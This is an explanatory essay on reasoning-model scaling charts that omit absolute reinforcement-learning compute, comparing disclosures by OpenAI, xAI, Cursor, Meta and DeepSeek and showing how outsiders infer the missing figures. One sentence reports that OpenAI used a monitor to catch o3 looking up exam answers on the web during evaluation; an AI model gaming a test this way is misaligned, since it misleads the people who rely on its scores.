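# Undisclosed compute in reasoning-model scaling charts and how outsiders reconstruct it

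## What is a reasoning model, and what would a complete scaling chart tell us?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released an early version of its first such model, o1, on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement, included two charts in which o1's score on a mathematics exam rose with compute, the amount of computation used to train or run the model. Other laboratories have since published similar charts. Most of these charts have no units on the compute axis and don't give the size of the training run, so readers can see that more compute helped but not how much was used. Analysts outside the laboratories have tried to work out the missing numbers. To follow their attempts, readers need a few terms and some familiarity with earlier scaling charts, which did include numbers.

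### How a reasoning model is made

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Given "The capital of France is", the model should assign a high probability to "Paris". If it doesn't, training adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers inside the network.

Reinforcement learning (RL) training comes later. The model attempts problems, and its developers update it according to the reward each attempt earns. Researchers call one complete attempt a rollout. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems automatically, describes the usual loop. The model writes several candidate solutions to a question, and a program scores each one 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The developers then change the model's parameters to make the solutions that scored 1 more likely.

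The reward comes from an automatic check, so this kind of training mostly uses mathematics and programming problems. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its own reasoning models, the model must put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a simple rule can compare it with the known answer. For a programming problem, software runs the model's code against prepared tests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model can solve a problem correctly and still fail the answer comparison because it wrote the answer in a different form.

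DeepSeek trained its first model of this type, R1-Zero, on 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts for each question, or 512 rollouts per step. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to about 5.3 million rollouts. The method scores each rollout relative to the others for the same question, by subtracting the average reward of the 16 from the rollout's own reward and dividing by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are correct, and we ignore the smaller reward for tidy formatting, the average is 0.25. Each correct rollout then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and the update pushes the model towards the correct ones. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, their rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from them, but generating them still uses compute. RL compute, the computation spent on RL training, therefore includes both generating the rollouts and updating the model.

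During this training, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. OpenAI calls the computation used in training train-time compute. DeepSeek then raised the score to 86.7% without further training by sampling several answers to each problem and taking the most common one. This gain came from test-time compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer a question. Letting a model write a longer chain of steps also uses more test-time compute.

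### FLOP, GPU-hours and logarithmic axes

Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. In pretraining, each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter to compute the model's prediction and about 4 more to work out how to adjust the parameters, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs roughly 6 × N × D FLOP. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

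A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour. Training R1-Zero took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours. Converting GPU-hours into FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the run achieved. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour at 30% utilisation, and half as many at 15%.

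Scaling charts nearly always put compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor. A tenfold increase is called a decade. If a model scores 40% after 1 unit of compute, 50% after 10 and 60% after 100, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of ten percentage points per decade. The line is straight even though the first ten-point gain takes 9 extra units of compute and the second takes 90.

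### What a scaling law claims

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. The strong empirical claim is that the formula holds over a wide range, so the results of small runs can predict those of large ones.

The best-known early example comes from OpenAI itself. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss of many pretrained models. Loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. For models of the best size for their budget, they found

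L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

where C is training compute in petaflop-days. They also defined that unit: 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Anyone with a calculator can use this. One petaflop-day should buy a loss of about 2.66, ten should buy about 2.37, and every further decade multiplies the loss by 0.89.

Besides the formula, the paper gives the ranges of model sizes (768 to 1.5 billion parameters) and dataset sizes (22 million to 23 billion tokens), the batch size, the usual number of training steps and a table of fitted constants. Kaplan and colleagues explained that their compute figure excluded the parameters that turn tokens into numbers and the computation that grows with context length. They also listed caveats, including that they had no solid theoretical understanding of why any of these laws held, which made it hard to know when to trust them.

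Two years later a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used those details to show that an important part of the result was wrong. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a laboratory with a growing budget should spend most of it on larger models and little of it on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One set of experiments fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and varied the model size within each. They found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion: ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each, where the earlier work implied 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Their fitted formula, for N parameters and D tokens, was

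L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. To test the conclusion, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as it had used for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

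The earlier paper went wrong partly because of its learning-rate schedule, the plan by which the size of each update shrinks as training proceeds. Kaplan and colleagues used the same fixed-length schedule for all their models and read off losses partway through. A model halfway through a long schedule has a higher loss than a model whose schedule was meant to end there, so short training looked worse than it was. They described the schedule in a few lines of their methods section and added that it made little difference to results at convergence. If they had left those lines out, Hoffmann and colleagues could still have found a different answer, but they would have had a harder time explaining the disagreement.

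Even the later paper did not disclose everything. It lists its models' configurations and explains how to count FLOP, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate its fits, had to rely on a partial reconstruction of the underlying data. Because the paper reports compute in absolute units, readers can still check its arithmetic. One appendix table lists a budget of 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 175 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, but the rule of 6 × N × D gives 1.26 × 10²⁵, so the printed exponent must be wrong. Readers could not catch such an error on an axis without numbers. This paper and the earlier one set the historical standard of disclosure for scaling charts, which is fairly modest.

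### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI departed from this practice in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no further details about the model's architecture (including its size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method "or similar". It cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models like GPT-4. OpenAI added that it planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

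The sentence does not separate the two reasons. A rival could obviously use a description of the training method, but the danger of publishing a single number for total compute is less clear, and OpenAI did not explain what it would be.

The report nevertheless includes scaling charts. For the first, OpenAI fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c to small models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on a body of internal code, and according to the report the prediction was highly accurate. A second chart shows a similar prediction for a subset of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, based on models that used at most a thousandth of the compute. The horizontal axis of both charts is training compute "normalized so that GPT-4 is 1".

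A normalised axis keeps every ratio, so a reader can tell that one model used a hundred times the compute of another and measure how much the loss falls with each tenfold increase in compute. But the axis doesn't show absolute compute, so nobody can place another laboratory's model on the chart. OpenAI also left out the fitted values of a, b and c, which is odd, because a change of units alters only a. It could have published all three with compute measured in multiples of GPT-4, and those values alone would not have disclosed the size of the run.

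Outsiders began guessing at once. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), written the same month, criticized the report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the model, and tried to infer GPT-4's size from the first chart and the older scaling laws. A model of the inferred size would have required about 28 trillion tokens of training text, twenty times the largest dataset reported at the time. At least one of the assumptions behind the estimate may well have been wrong, but outsiders could not tell which from the chart.

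In the same report, OpenAI wrote that predicting future capabilities is important for safety, and that it hoped registering such predictions before large training runs would become a common goal in the field. The undisclosed compute in the charts is at odds with that hope, because a prediction that only OpenAI can check is much less useful to the rest of the field than to OpenAI.

### What a chart of RL compute must state

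Charts of RL compute need more explanation than pretraining charts because RL training starts from an existing model and its results usually appear as exam scores, which depend on how long the model is allowed to work on each question. A reader needs five things to use such a chart.

1. The unit. FLOP is best; GPU-hours will do if the chip and the utilisation come with them. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), an open study, reports its compute in GPU-hours on a named chip and fits a curve with an explicit asymptote, the score that training approaches as compute grows without limit.

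2. What the figure counts. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training examples and 41,000 for the final R1 model. One could defend either 41,000 or the total of 147,000 as the cost of R1, and neither includes pretraining or the earlier trials on a smaller model. Definitions also change slopes: Kaplan and colleagues obtained an exponent of 0.057 for compute as they had actually spent it and 0.050 after correcting for inefficient batch sizes.

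3. The base model, meaning the pretrained model from which RL training began. It fixes the score at the left edge of the chart, which for R1-Zero was 15.6%, and its size largely determines what each token of a rollout costs.

4. The number of runs. Ten dots may be ten separate runs or one run measured ten times, and the mistake that Hoffmann and colleagues found came from treating points partway through a run as if they were finished runs. Whether RL training suffers from the same distortion is a separate matter, but a reader who does not know which kind of dot is on the chart cannot even ask.

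5. The answering budget at each point: how many tokens the model could write per question, and how many attempts it had. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's rollouts from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both the score and the length of the answers jumped. On a chart of score against RL compute, that jump would look like a sudden return on training. *T1* (2025), a paper on another reasoning model, handles this well by plotting accuracy against the maximum answer length, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, with a separate curve for each stage of training, although it labels those stages only as percentages of the training steps.

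## What did the laboratories publish, and what did they leave out?

No announcement by OpenAI, xAI, Cursor or Meta described below supplies all five of the things that a chart of RL compute needs. Some leave out much more than others, which matters to anyone trying to recover the missing numbers. Four levels of disclosure cover the cases:

1. No chart. The laboratory publishes neither a curve of scores against RL compute nor any figure for RL compute.
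2. Shape only. A chart shows scores rising with RL compute, but the compute axis has no usable numbers. A reader can see whether the line is straight or bends.
3. Ratios only. The chart or the accompanying text shows that one run used, say, ten times the compute of another.
4. Absolute amounts. The laboratory gives FLOP, or GPU-hours on a named chip, or enough detail about the rollouts for a reader to calculate the total.

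The levels cover only RL compute. Readers can know exactly how many tokens a model used at test time and still know nothing about its training, as happened with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024.

### The o1 charts

The two charts in OpenAI's o1 post are scatter plots of AIME accuracy against compute, one for training compute and the other for test-time compute. The vertical axes show pass@1 accuracy, the share of problems the model solves in a single attempt. The horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers.

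In the text, OpenAI called the training process "highly data-efficient" but did not give the amount of data. It wrote that the constraints on scaling the method differ substantially from those of pretraining, but did not list them. It also did not name a base model, give a run size, or explain whether the dots in the training panel came from separate runs or from one run measured at several points.

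OpenAI disclosed much more about scores than about compute. On the 2024 AIME, its older model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to pick among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Readers therefore know how many attempts o1 made, but not how many tokens it generated in each. OpenAI ran these tests at what it called the maximal test-time compute setting, but did not say how much compute that setting used.

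It's also unclear whether the training panel uses that setting. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, reads the scores in the panel as rising from about 33% to about 66%, but OpenAI's table gives o1 74.4%. The difference might be because the model had a smaller answering budget in the training panel, or because the last dot is an earlier version of o1, but the post doesn't give the reason.

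Outsiders noticed the missing numbers immediately, although they mostly asked about the other panel. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, published its first tests a day later in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It reproduced the chart, called test-time scaling "the big new story" and noted that OpenAI had shared no efficiency numbers. ARC Prize could still time the models. The preview version of o1 took 70 hours to work through 400 public puzzles, while GPT-4o took 30 minutes. Anyone with access to a model can time its answers, but people outside the laboratory have no similar way to measure a training run that has already finished.

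Ord reproduces a version of the o1 chart with numbers, which give compute only in relative terms and confirm that each panel covers a factor of a hundred. He had only the original chart when he wrote the first version of his essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, dated 20 October 2025. He judged from it that the axes spanned almost exactly two orders of magnitude, and wrote that the test-time panel was "almost certainly" a case of accuracy climbing from 20% to 80% with a hundred times the compute. In the November version, which includes the labelled chart, he dropped "almost certainly" and changed a complaint about the removal of "all numbers" from the o1 charts to "all absolute numbers".

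The source of the labelled version is less certain. Ord credits it to "OpenAI (2025)", but his reference list has two OpenAI entries for that year, marked a and b, and both are product announcements for later models. The source is probably OpenAI's February 2025 paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, which is a close but not conclusive match. Its second figure pairs RL training with test-time compute on competition mathematics, and the text beside it repeats the o1 post's claim that more of either gives better results.

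The paper gives no run sizes in its text. It describes o1-ioi, a version of o1 that OpenAI trained further on programming problems for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With this "additional training compute", the model's rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, rose from 1,673 to 1,807. OpenAI also wrote that it had trained o3 with "significantly greater compute resources than o1". A reader can't turn either phrase into a number. The paper's counts of attempts at the Olympiad are also inconsistent. One passage gives 10,000 attempts for each subtask and another gives 10,000 for each problem. Each problem has several subtasks, so the first total is several times the second.

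### The o3 preview and the o3 launch

OpenAI first showed results for o3 on 20 December 2024, at an event where ARC Prize presented the model's scores on ARC-AGI. These results became famous partly for their cost. They concern only test-time compute, though people sometimes cite them as evidence about scaling in general.

At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3 with either 6 or 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% with 6 attempts and 87.5% with 1,024 on 100 semi-private puzzles. On 400 public puzzles, the scores were 82.8% and 91.5%, respectively.

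The original version of that page listed a cost of $6,677 for the smaller configuration on the public puzzles. It listed the larger configuration's cost as "not available", because OpenAI had not settled the pricing, but gave its compute as roughly 172 times that of the smaller one. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the wording the same day.

Multiplying the smaller configuration's cost on the public puzzles by the ratio of 172 gives about $1.15 million for the larger configuration. The token counts in ARC Prize's table suggest a lower figure. On the semi-private puzzles, the model wrote 33.5 million tokens in the smaller configuration and 5.7 billion in the larger, a ratio of 170, which is consistent with 172. On the public puzzles, it wrote 111 million and 9.5 billion, a ratio of only 86. At the same price per token, the larger configuration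 would have cost about $570,000 on the public puzzles. Readers could not detect this discrepancy from the ratio alone. Either the ratio of 172 doesn't apply to the public puzzles or one of the token counts is wrong.

ARC Prize has since recalculated the dollar costs twice using new prices, though the compute had not changed. In March 2025 it used the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, and in December 2025 it used $80 per million tokens. Three of the four rows in the table match the December price. The fourth still lists $66,772 for the run that originally cost $6,677, though 111 million tokens at $80 per million come to $8,880. Dollar figures are convenient for customers deciding whether to use a model, but they are a poor measure of compute because they change with the price even when the computation stays the same.

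ARC Prize learned only that OpenAI had included 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles in o3's training, and had no details of the RL run. OpenAI later confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 was not the preview version ARC Prize had tested. The preview has absolute amounts for test-time compute but no chart for RL compute.

OpenAI came closer to disclosing something about training when it launched the finished o3 on 16 April 2025. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had "pushed an additional order of magnitude" in both training compute and test-time reasoning, and still saw clear gains. The sentence comes in a passage about reinforcement learning, so the training compute is presumably RL compute.

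A chart supporting this claim appeared at 18:45 in the launch livestream. It plots AIME scores for o1 and o3 against compute, with o3's final version at ten times the compute of o1. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI and its use of compute, the presenters explained nothing beyond what was visible on the chart. Epoch AI inferred that the horizontal axis most likely measured RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scores around 25% on AIME, which was then a difficult exam for AI models. If the axis included pretraining, that model would have had almost none, and it would be strange for it to solve any of the problems.

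This is a good argument, but readers shouldn't have needed it. It also doesn't settle how OpenAI counts RL compute, and Epoch AI points out that nobody outside the company knows. The figure could include only the main run, or earlier experiments as well. Some laboratories also train a model on worked examples of reasoning before RL begins, and the figure could include or exclude this stage.

OpenAI documented its scores carefully in footnotes to the launch post, but the published text has no equivalent note about the training compute. In one footnote, the company explains that it excluded 23 problems from a coding benchmark because they would not run on its systems. In another, it describes the monitor it used to catch the model looking up exam answers on the web.

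### Grok 4 and GPT-5

On 9 July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 and promoted the scale of its RL training. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company ran RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, using more than ten times as much compute as before. The launch video included a bar chart, which Ord reproduces, showing pretraining compute in white and RL compute in orange for several generations of Grok. The bars have no numbers. In the last bar, the orange part is about as large as the white, but this may not mean that xAI used equal amounts of compute for both.

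To calculate the absolute amount of compute from the figure of 200,000 GPUs, a reader would also need the length of the run, the type of chip, the share of the cluster used for the run and the utilisation.

Several ratios circulated at the launch, each with a different baseline. In *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, an article for The Information, Palazzolo reported xAI's claim that Grok 4 had used ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. R&D World quoted Musk as saying that Grok 4 had a hundred times more training than Grok 2, a figure that presumably includes pretraining. It also reported xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba's claim that Grok 4 had ten times more RL compute than any rival model.

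Ba's claim is hard to take at face value. To make the comparison, xAI would have needed to know how much RL compute OpenAI had used for o3, but OpenAI had published only the ratio of that amount to o1's. Ba may have had good private information or a reasonable estimate, but readers can't check either.

The written claim of a tenfold increase is also ambiguous, because xAI did not say whether it meant actual computation or effective compute, which is adjusted for better methods. In the same passage, xAI reported that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times more compute-efficient. The natural reading is that the tenfold increase refers to actual computation, with the efficiency gain on top. If it refers to effective compute, the actual increase could have been less than twofold.

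xAI's post also contains a chart headed "Performance over training". It plots accuracy on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of academic questions, against an axis marked only "Compute". Separate series show the model with and without tools such as a web browser. There is another series marked "TTC", presumably test-time compute. If so, the chart puts gains from training and gains from longer or repeated answering next to each other on one unlabelled axis, and a reader can't tell whether a given distance along it means the same thing in both cases. The launch as a whole belongs at the level of ratios because of the claims in words. This chart alone would be shape only.

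OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to Ord, the charts in the announcement compare it with o3 at different numbers of tokens, so they show test-time compute. He knew of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any benchmark other than AIME. OpenAI had disclosed a ratio for RL compute with o3, but there is no known chart of RL compute for GPT-5. Ord suggested that GPT-5 might have had ten times o3's RL compute, which he inferred from its scores.

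Ord had no comparable curves from other leading companies, which he said often treat such data as confidential. The closest Anthropic came to giving a figure was a remark by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI. Amodei wrote that all companies were still spending little on RL, and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains. Epoch AI could not tell whether these amounts referred to a particular model or were just illustrative.

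### Composer, SWE-1.6 and Muse Spark

By early 2026, companies that build programming tools were making similar claims. Cursor, which makes a code editor, released its Composer 1.5 model on 9 February. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reported that the company had scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, starting from the same pretrained model. It also reported that post-training (RL and any other training after pretraining) had used more compute than pretraining the base model.

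Cursor did not name the base model, so its comparison with pretraining does not give an absolute amount of compute. If nearly all the post-training was RL, the two ratios together imply that Composer 1's RL run used more than about a twentieth of the pretraining compute.

The accompanying chart shows Composer 1.5 passing its predecessor and continuing to improve on Cursor's internal benchmark of real coding problems. Outsiders can't check any point on this chart, because only Cursor can run the benchmark. With a chart of AIME scores, they could at least check the last point by giving the released model the same problems. Cursor did publish the finished model's score on a public test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, but a single score doesn't show how performance changed during training.

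Cursor was more open about its next models. In its May 2026 post on Composer 2.5, it disclosed that it had built both that model and Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Outsiders can estimate a known model's pretraining compute from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. A claim that RL used more compute than pretraining would then give them a rough minimum for RL in FLOP. For its next model, which was much larger and being trained from scratch, Cursor gave another ratio, ten times more total compute.

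Cognition, which makes an AI software engineer, also published a ratio early in 2026. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that better RL methods and infrastructure had "unlocked" two orders of magnitude more compute since the previous model, SWE-1.5. They kept the same pretrained model, and the unfinished SWE-1.6 scored 11% higher on a public coding benchmark. "Unlocked" may mean only that the extra compute had become available, and Cognition may not have used all of it by the time of the preview.

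Meta took a different approach in *Introducing Muse Spark* (8 April 2026). One section covers how the model improves with pretraining, RL and test-time reasoning, and its two RL plots show the benefits of "scaling RL compute (measured in steps)". A step is one round of attempts followed by an update, as in DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero.

The left-hand plot shows results on the training problems themselves. Meta reports that pass@1 and pass@16 (the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 16 attempts) both grow log-linearly, each forming a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The plot includes pass@16 because RL can raise pass@1 by making a model repeat one successful approach and abandon the others, which would make pass@16 stall or fall. Meta takes the rise in both as evidence that the model became more reliable without becoming less varied.

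The right-hand plot shows accuracy on held-out problems, which Meta kept out of training, because good results on training problems may partly reflect memory. For these problems, Meta claims smooth improvement, which is a weaker claim than log-linear growth. Meta also calls the gains predictable, but the text includes no fitted formula or prediction made before the run. OpenAI at least claimed to have these in its GPT-4 report.

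The compute used in a training step depends on how many problems it covers, how many rollouts each problem gets and how long the rollouts are, so a count of steps doesn't measure compute. Meta's text gives none of these figures, nor the total number of steps. The length of the rollouts probably also changed during the run. Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning, and on AIME and some other tests the model first improved by thinking longer, then solved problems with far fewer tokens, and finally lengthened its answers again. If its training rollouts followed the same pattern, a step in the middle of training used less compute than the steps before it, so twice as many steps would not mean twice the compute, even on an axis with every step numbered. Muse Spark therefore belongs at the "shape only" level.

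Meta had better units available, since its section on pretraining compared training methods by the FLOP they needed to reach a given performance. It reported that its new method needed less than a tenth of the compute used for its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick. This figure is also only a ratio, but it compares amounts of compute.

### The announcements side by side

The table compares the charts and their accompanying claims. It does not include models from Anthropic or Google, or the more recent OpenAI models, but this is not evidence that the companies published no such charts for them.

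| Announcement | Benchmark | Quantity on the compute axis | Units and tick marks | Run size | Base model | Number of runs | Level for RL compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 post, September 2024 (OpenAI) | AIME | Training compute; test-time compute | Log scale, no numbers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Shape only |
| o3 preview, December 2024 (ARC Prize) | ARC-AGI-1 | Test-time compute only | Attempts, tokens, dollars | No RL figure | Not stated | No RL chart | No chart |
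| Labelled o1 chart, 2025 (reproduced by Ord) | AIME | Training compute; test-time compute | Log scale, relative numbers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Ratios only |
| o3 launch chart, April 2025 (described by Epoch AI) | AIME | Most likely RL compute | Log scale, relative amounts | 10 times o1 | Not stated | At least two, for o1 and o3 | Ratios only |
| Grok 4 bars, July 2025 (reproduced by Ord) | None | Pretraining and RL compute | Bars, no numbers | 10 times Grok 3's RL; 200,000 GPUs for an unstated time | Not stated | Not stated | Ratios only |
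| Grok 4 performance chart, July 2025 (xAI) | Humanity's Last Exam, text only | "Compute" | None | As above | Not stated | Not stated | Shape only |
| GPT-5 charts, August 2025 (described by Ord) | SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, among others | Test-time tokens | Tokens | No RL figure known | Not stated | No RL chart known | No chart |
| Composer 1.5, February 2026 (Cursor) | Internal coding benchmark | RL training, going by the text | None in the text | 20 times Composer 1's RL | Same as Composer 1, unnamed | Not in the text | Ratios only |
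| Muse Spark, April 2026 (Meta) | Training problems; held-out set | RL compute | Steps, with no total in the text | Not in the text | Meta's own, size not in the text | Not in the text | Shape only |

None of these gives absolute amounts, but some developers of reasoning models have published them. DeepSeek published GPU-hours for R1-Zero and R1. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia reported 140,000 H100 hours for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Nvidia also specified that the model generated rollouts with 8-bit numbers and that the updates used 16-bit numbers. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second in the 8-bit format, so the choice of format affects any conversion from hours to FLOP.

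Microsoft's report on Phi-4-reasoning includes the kind of detail that would make Meta's step counts useful. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft trained the model for 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem. That makes 46,080 rollouts, and a graph of their average length lets a reader estimate the number of tokens. R1-Zero also used 512 rollouts per step but ran for 10,400 steps. A chart that labelled both runs only as "RL compute" would not show that R1-Zero used more than 100 times as many rollouts.

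If OpenAI published the FLOP behind any one dot on the o3 launch chart, and what it included in that count, readers could work out the rest by multiplication.

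## What can be read from a compute axis that has no units?

An axis without units still holds some information, provided the line on it is straight. Suppose a model's score follows the formula

score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where C is RL compute in FLOP. The number b is the slope per decade, because multiplying C by ten adds 1 to its logarithm and therefore adds b to the score. The number a sets the height of the line. Now suppose the laboratory plots compute in a private unit worth k FLOP and keeps k secret. If a run used u of these units, then C = k × u. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

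score = (a + b × log₁₀ k) + b × log₁₀(u)

The secret k changes only the term in brackets. It slides the whole line left or right and leaves the slope alone.

Suppose a model scores 40% after 10²³ FLOP of RL and 55% after 10²⁴. A reader can see from the chart that the score rises 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, whether the axis labels the two runs 1 and 10 or 7 and 70. But the reader can't tell that the next 15 points would take another 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A second laboratory that needs a thousand times as much compute for every score could publish the same chart, though its next 15 points would take another 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP and cost a thousand times as much.

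Ord made a related point about test-time compute in his essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, January 2025). A new method that moves a curve to the left on a logarithmic axis reduces the compute needed for every score by the same factor. Ord considers this less impressive than a steeper slope or a higher plateau. On his view, an axis without units hides the less important kind of progress, though those who pay for the training may disagree.

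Ord also warns against reading too much into a straight line. *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study of brute force, ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. Its curves were also roughly straight between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force, but he found little evidence of it in the numbers OpenAI had shared.

To measure a slope per decade, a reader must know how long a decade is on the axis, and tick marks can show this even without numbers. On a logarithmic axis, the small marks for 2 through 9 get closer together as they approach 10, and the pattern starts again at each power of ten. The gap from 1 to 2 takes up 30% of the decade, and the gap from 9 to 10 less than 5%. Ord counted two decades on each o1 panel before he had the version with relative numbers. His later paper describes that version as having "labels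 (and major tick marks)", so the original presumably had only the small marks. Because of those marks, the o1 chart is closer to the "ratios only" level than its lack of numbers suggests.

If the axis has no tick marks, readers also can't work out the slope. A rise of 33 points is 16.5 points per tenfold increase in compute if the axis spans a factor of 100, but 8.25 if it spans a factor of 10,000.

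### A fixed cost bends the line

The algebra assumes that the axis measures only the compute that varies from dot to dot. If a laboratory adds pretraining compute, P, to every dot, the axis shows P + R, where R is RL compute, but the score still depends on R. Early in the RL run, R is tiny compared with P, so the score rises while the total barely changes. Once R is much larger than P, adding P makes almost no difference.

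The table shows this for a true slope of 15 points per decade of RL compute. Each row covers one decade, so the gain in every row is 15 points.

| RL compute (multiples of pretraining) | Total compute (same unit) | Decades of total compute | Apparent slope per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 0.04 | 405 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 0.26 | 58 |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 0.74 | 20 |
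| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 0.96 | 15.6 |

The apparent slope at any point is b × (1 + P/R), which falls as R grows. A reader who measured it early in the run would therefore think RL extremely productive, and one who saw the whole curve might think that returns had collapsed, even though they were constant throughout.

Extra compute that grows in proportion to the main run doesn't change the slope. If a laboratory spends two GPU-hours on failed experiments for every GPU-hour of the main run, and counts them, every dot moves to the right by the same factor of three. A reader can't tell from the chart that the experiments are included.

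### Steps are not compute when answers get longer

Some charts measure compute in training steps. If every step uses the same amount of compute, the slope is the same as it would be with compute on the axis. But reasoning models usually generate longer rollouts as RL proceeds, so later steps use more compute.

Suppose the average rollout starts at L₀ tokens and grows by g tokens with each step, while the number of rollouts per step stays fixed. After s steps, the number of tokens generated is proportional to

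L₀ × s + g × s² / 2

For a given model, compute is roughly proportional to tokens. If response length grows linearly with training steps, compute in a long run grows as the square of the number of steps. Ten times the steps then takes a hundred times the compute, so a slope of 20 points per decade (tenfold increase) of steps is only 10 points per decade of compute. More generally, if length grows as the power p of the number of steps, the slope per decade of compute is the slope per decade of steps divided by p + 1.

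DeepSeek's R1-Zero comes fairly close to the linear case. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a plot of average rollout length, which by eye rises almost steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over the first 8,000 steps. On those figures, rollouts averaged 925 tokens over the first 800 steps and 4,750 over the first 8,000, so ten times the steps took about 51 times the tokens, which is 1.7 decades. Because rollouts started at 500 tokens and not at zero, the slope falls by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2. A slope of 20 per decade of steps would become about 12 per decade of tokens.

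Other models behave less regularly. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of RL on openly available base models, answers from DeepSeek-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 training iterations, while its performance more than tripled. Longer answers can also be a fault. In the same study, Mistral-7B-v0.1 became unstable, and many of its answers ran until they hit the length limit. Models in this state tend to repeat themselves, which uses compute without improving the reasoning.

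*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), a paper on RL for mathematics and programming, describes training a 7-billion-parameter model, at first with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer. The model had to compress its reasoning, so its scores fell, and they recovered only after 1,000 to 2,000 steps. The developers then raised the limit to 16,000. Within 500 steps, the average answer grew from 4,000 tokens to about 6,500 and accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 55% to 62%, after which both levelled off. Once answer length is flat, each step again takes about the same amount of compute. Readers therefore can't correct a chart plotted in steps by simply halving its slope, because the correction depends on how answer length changed during that run.

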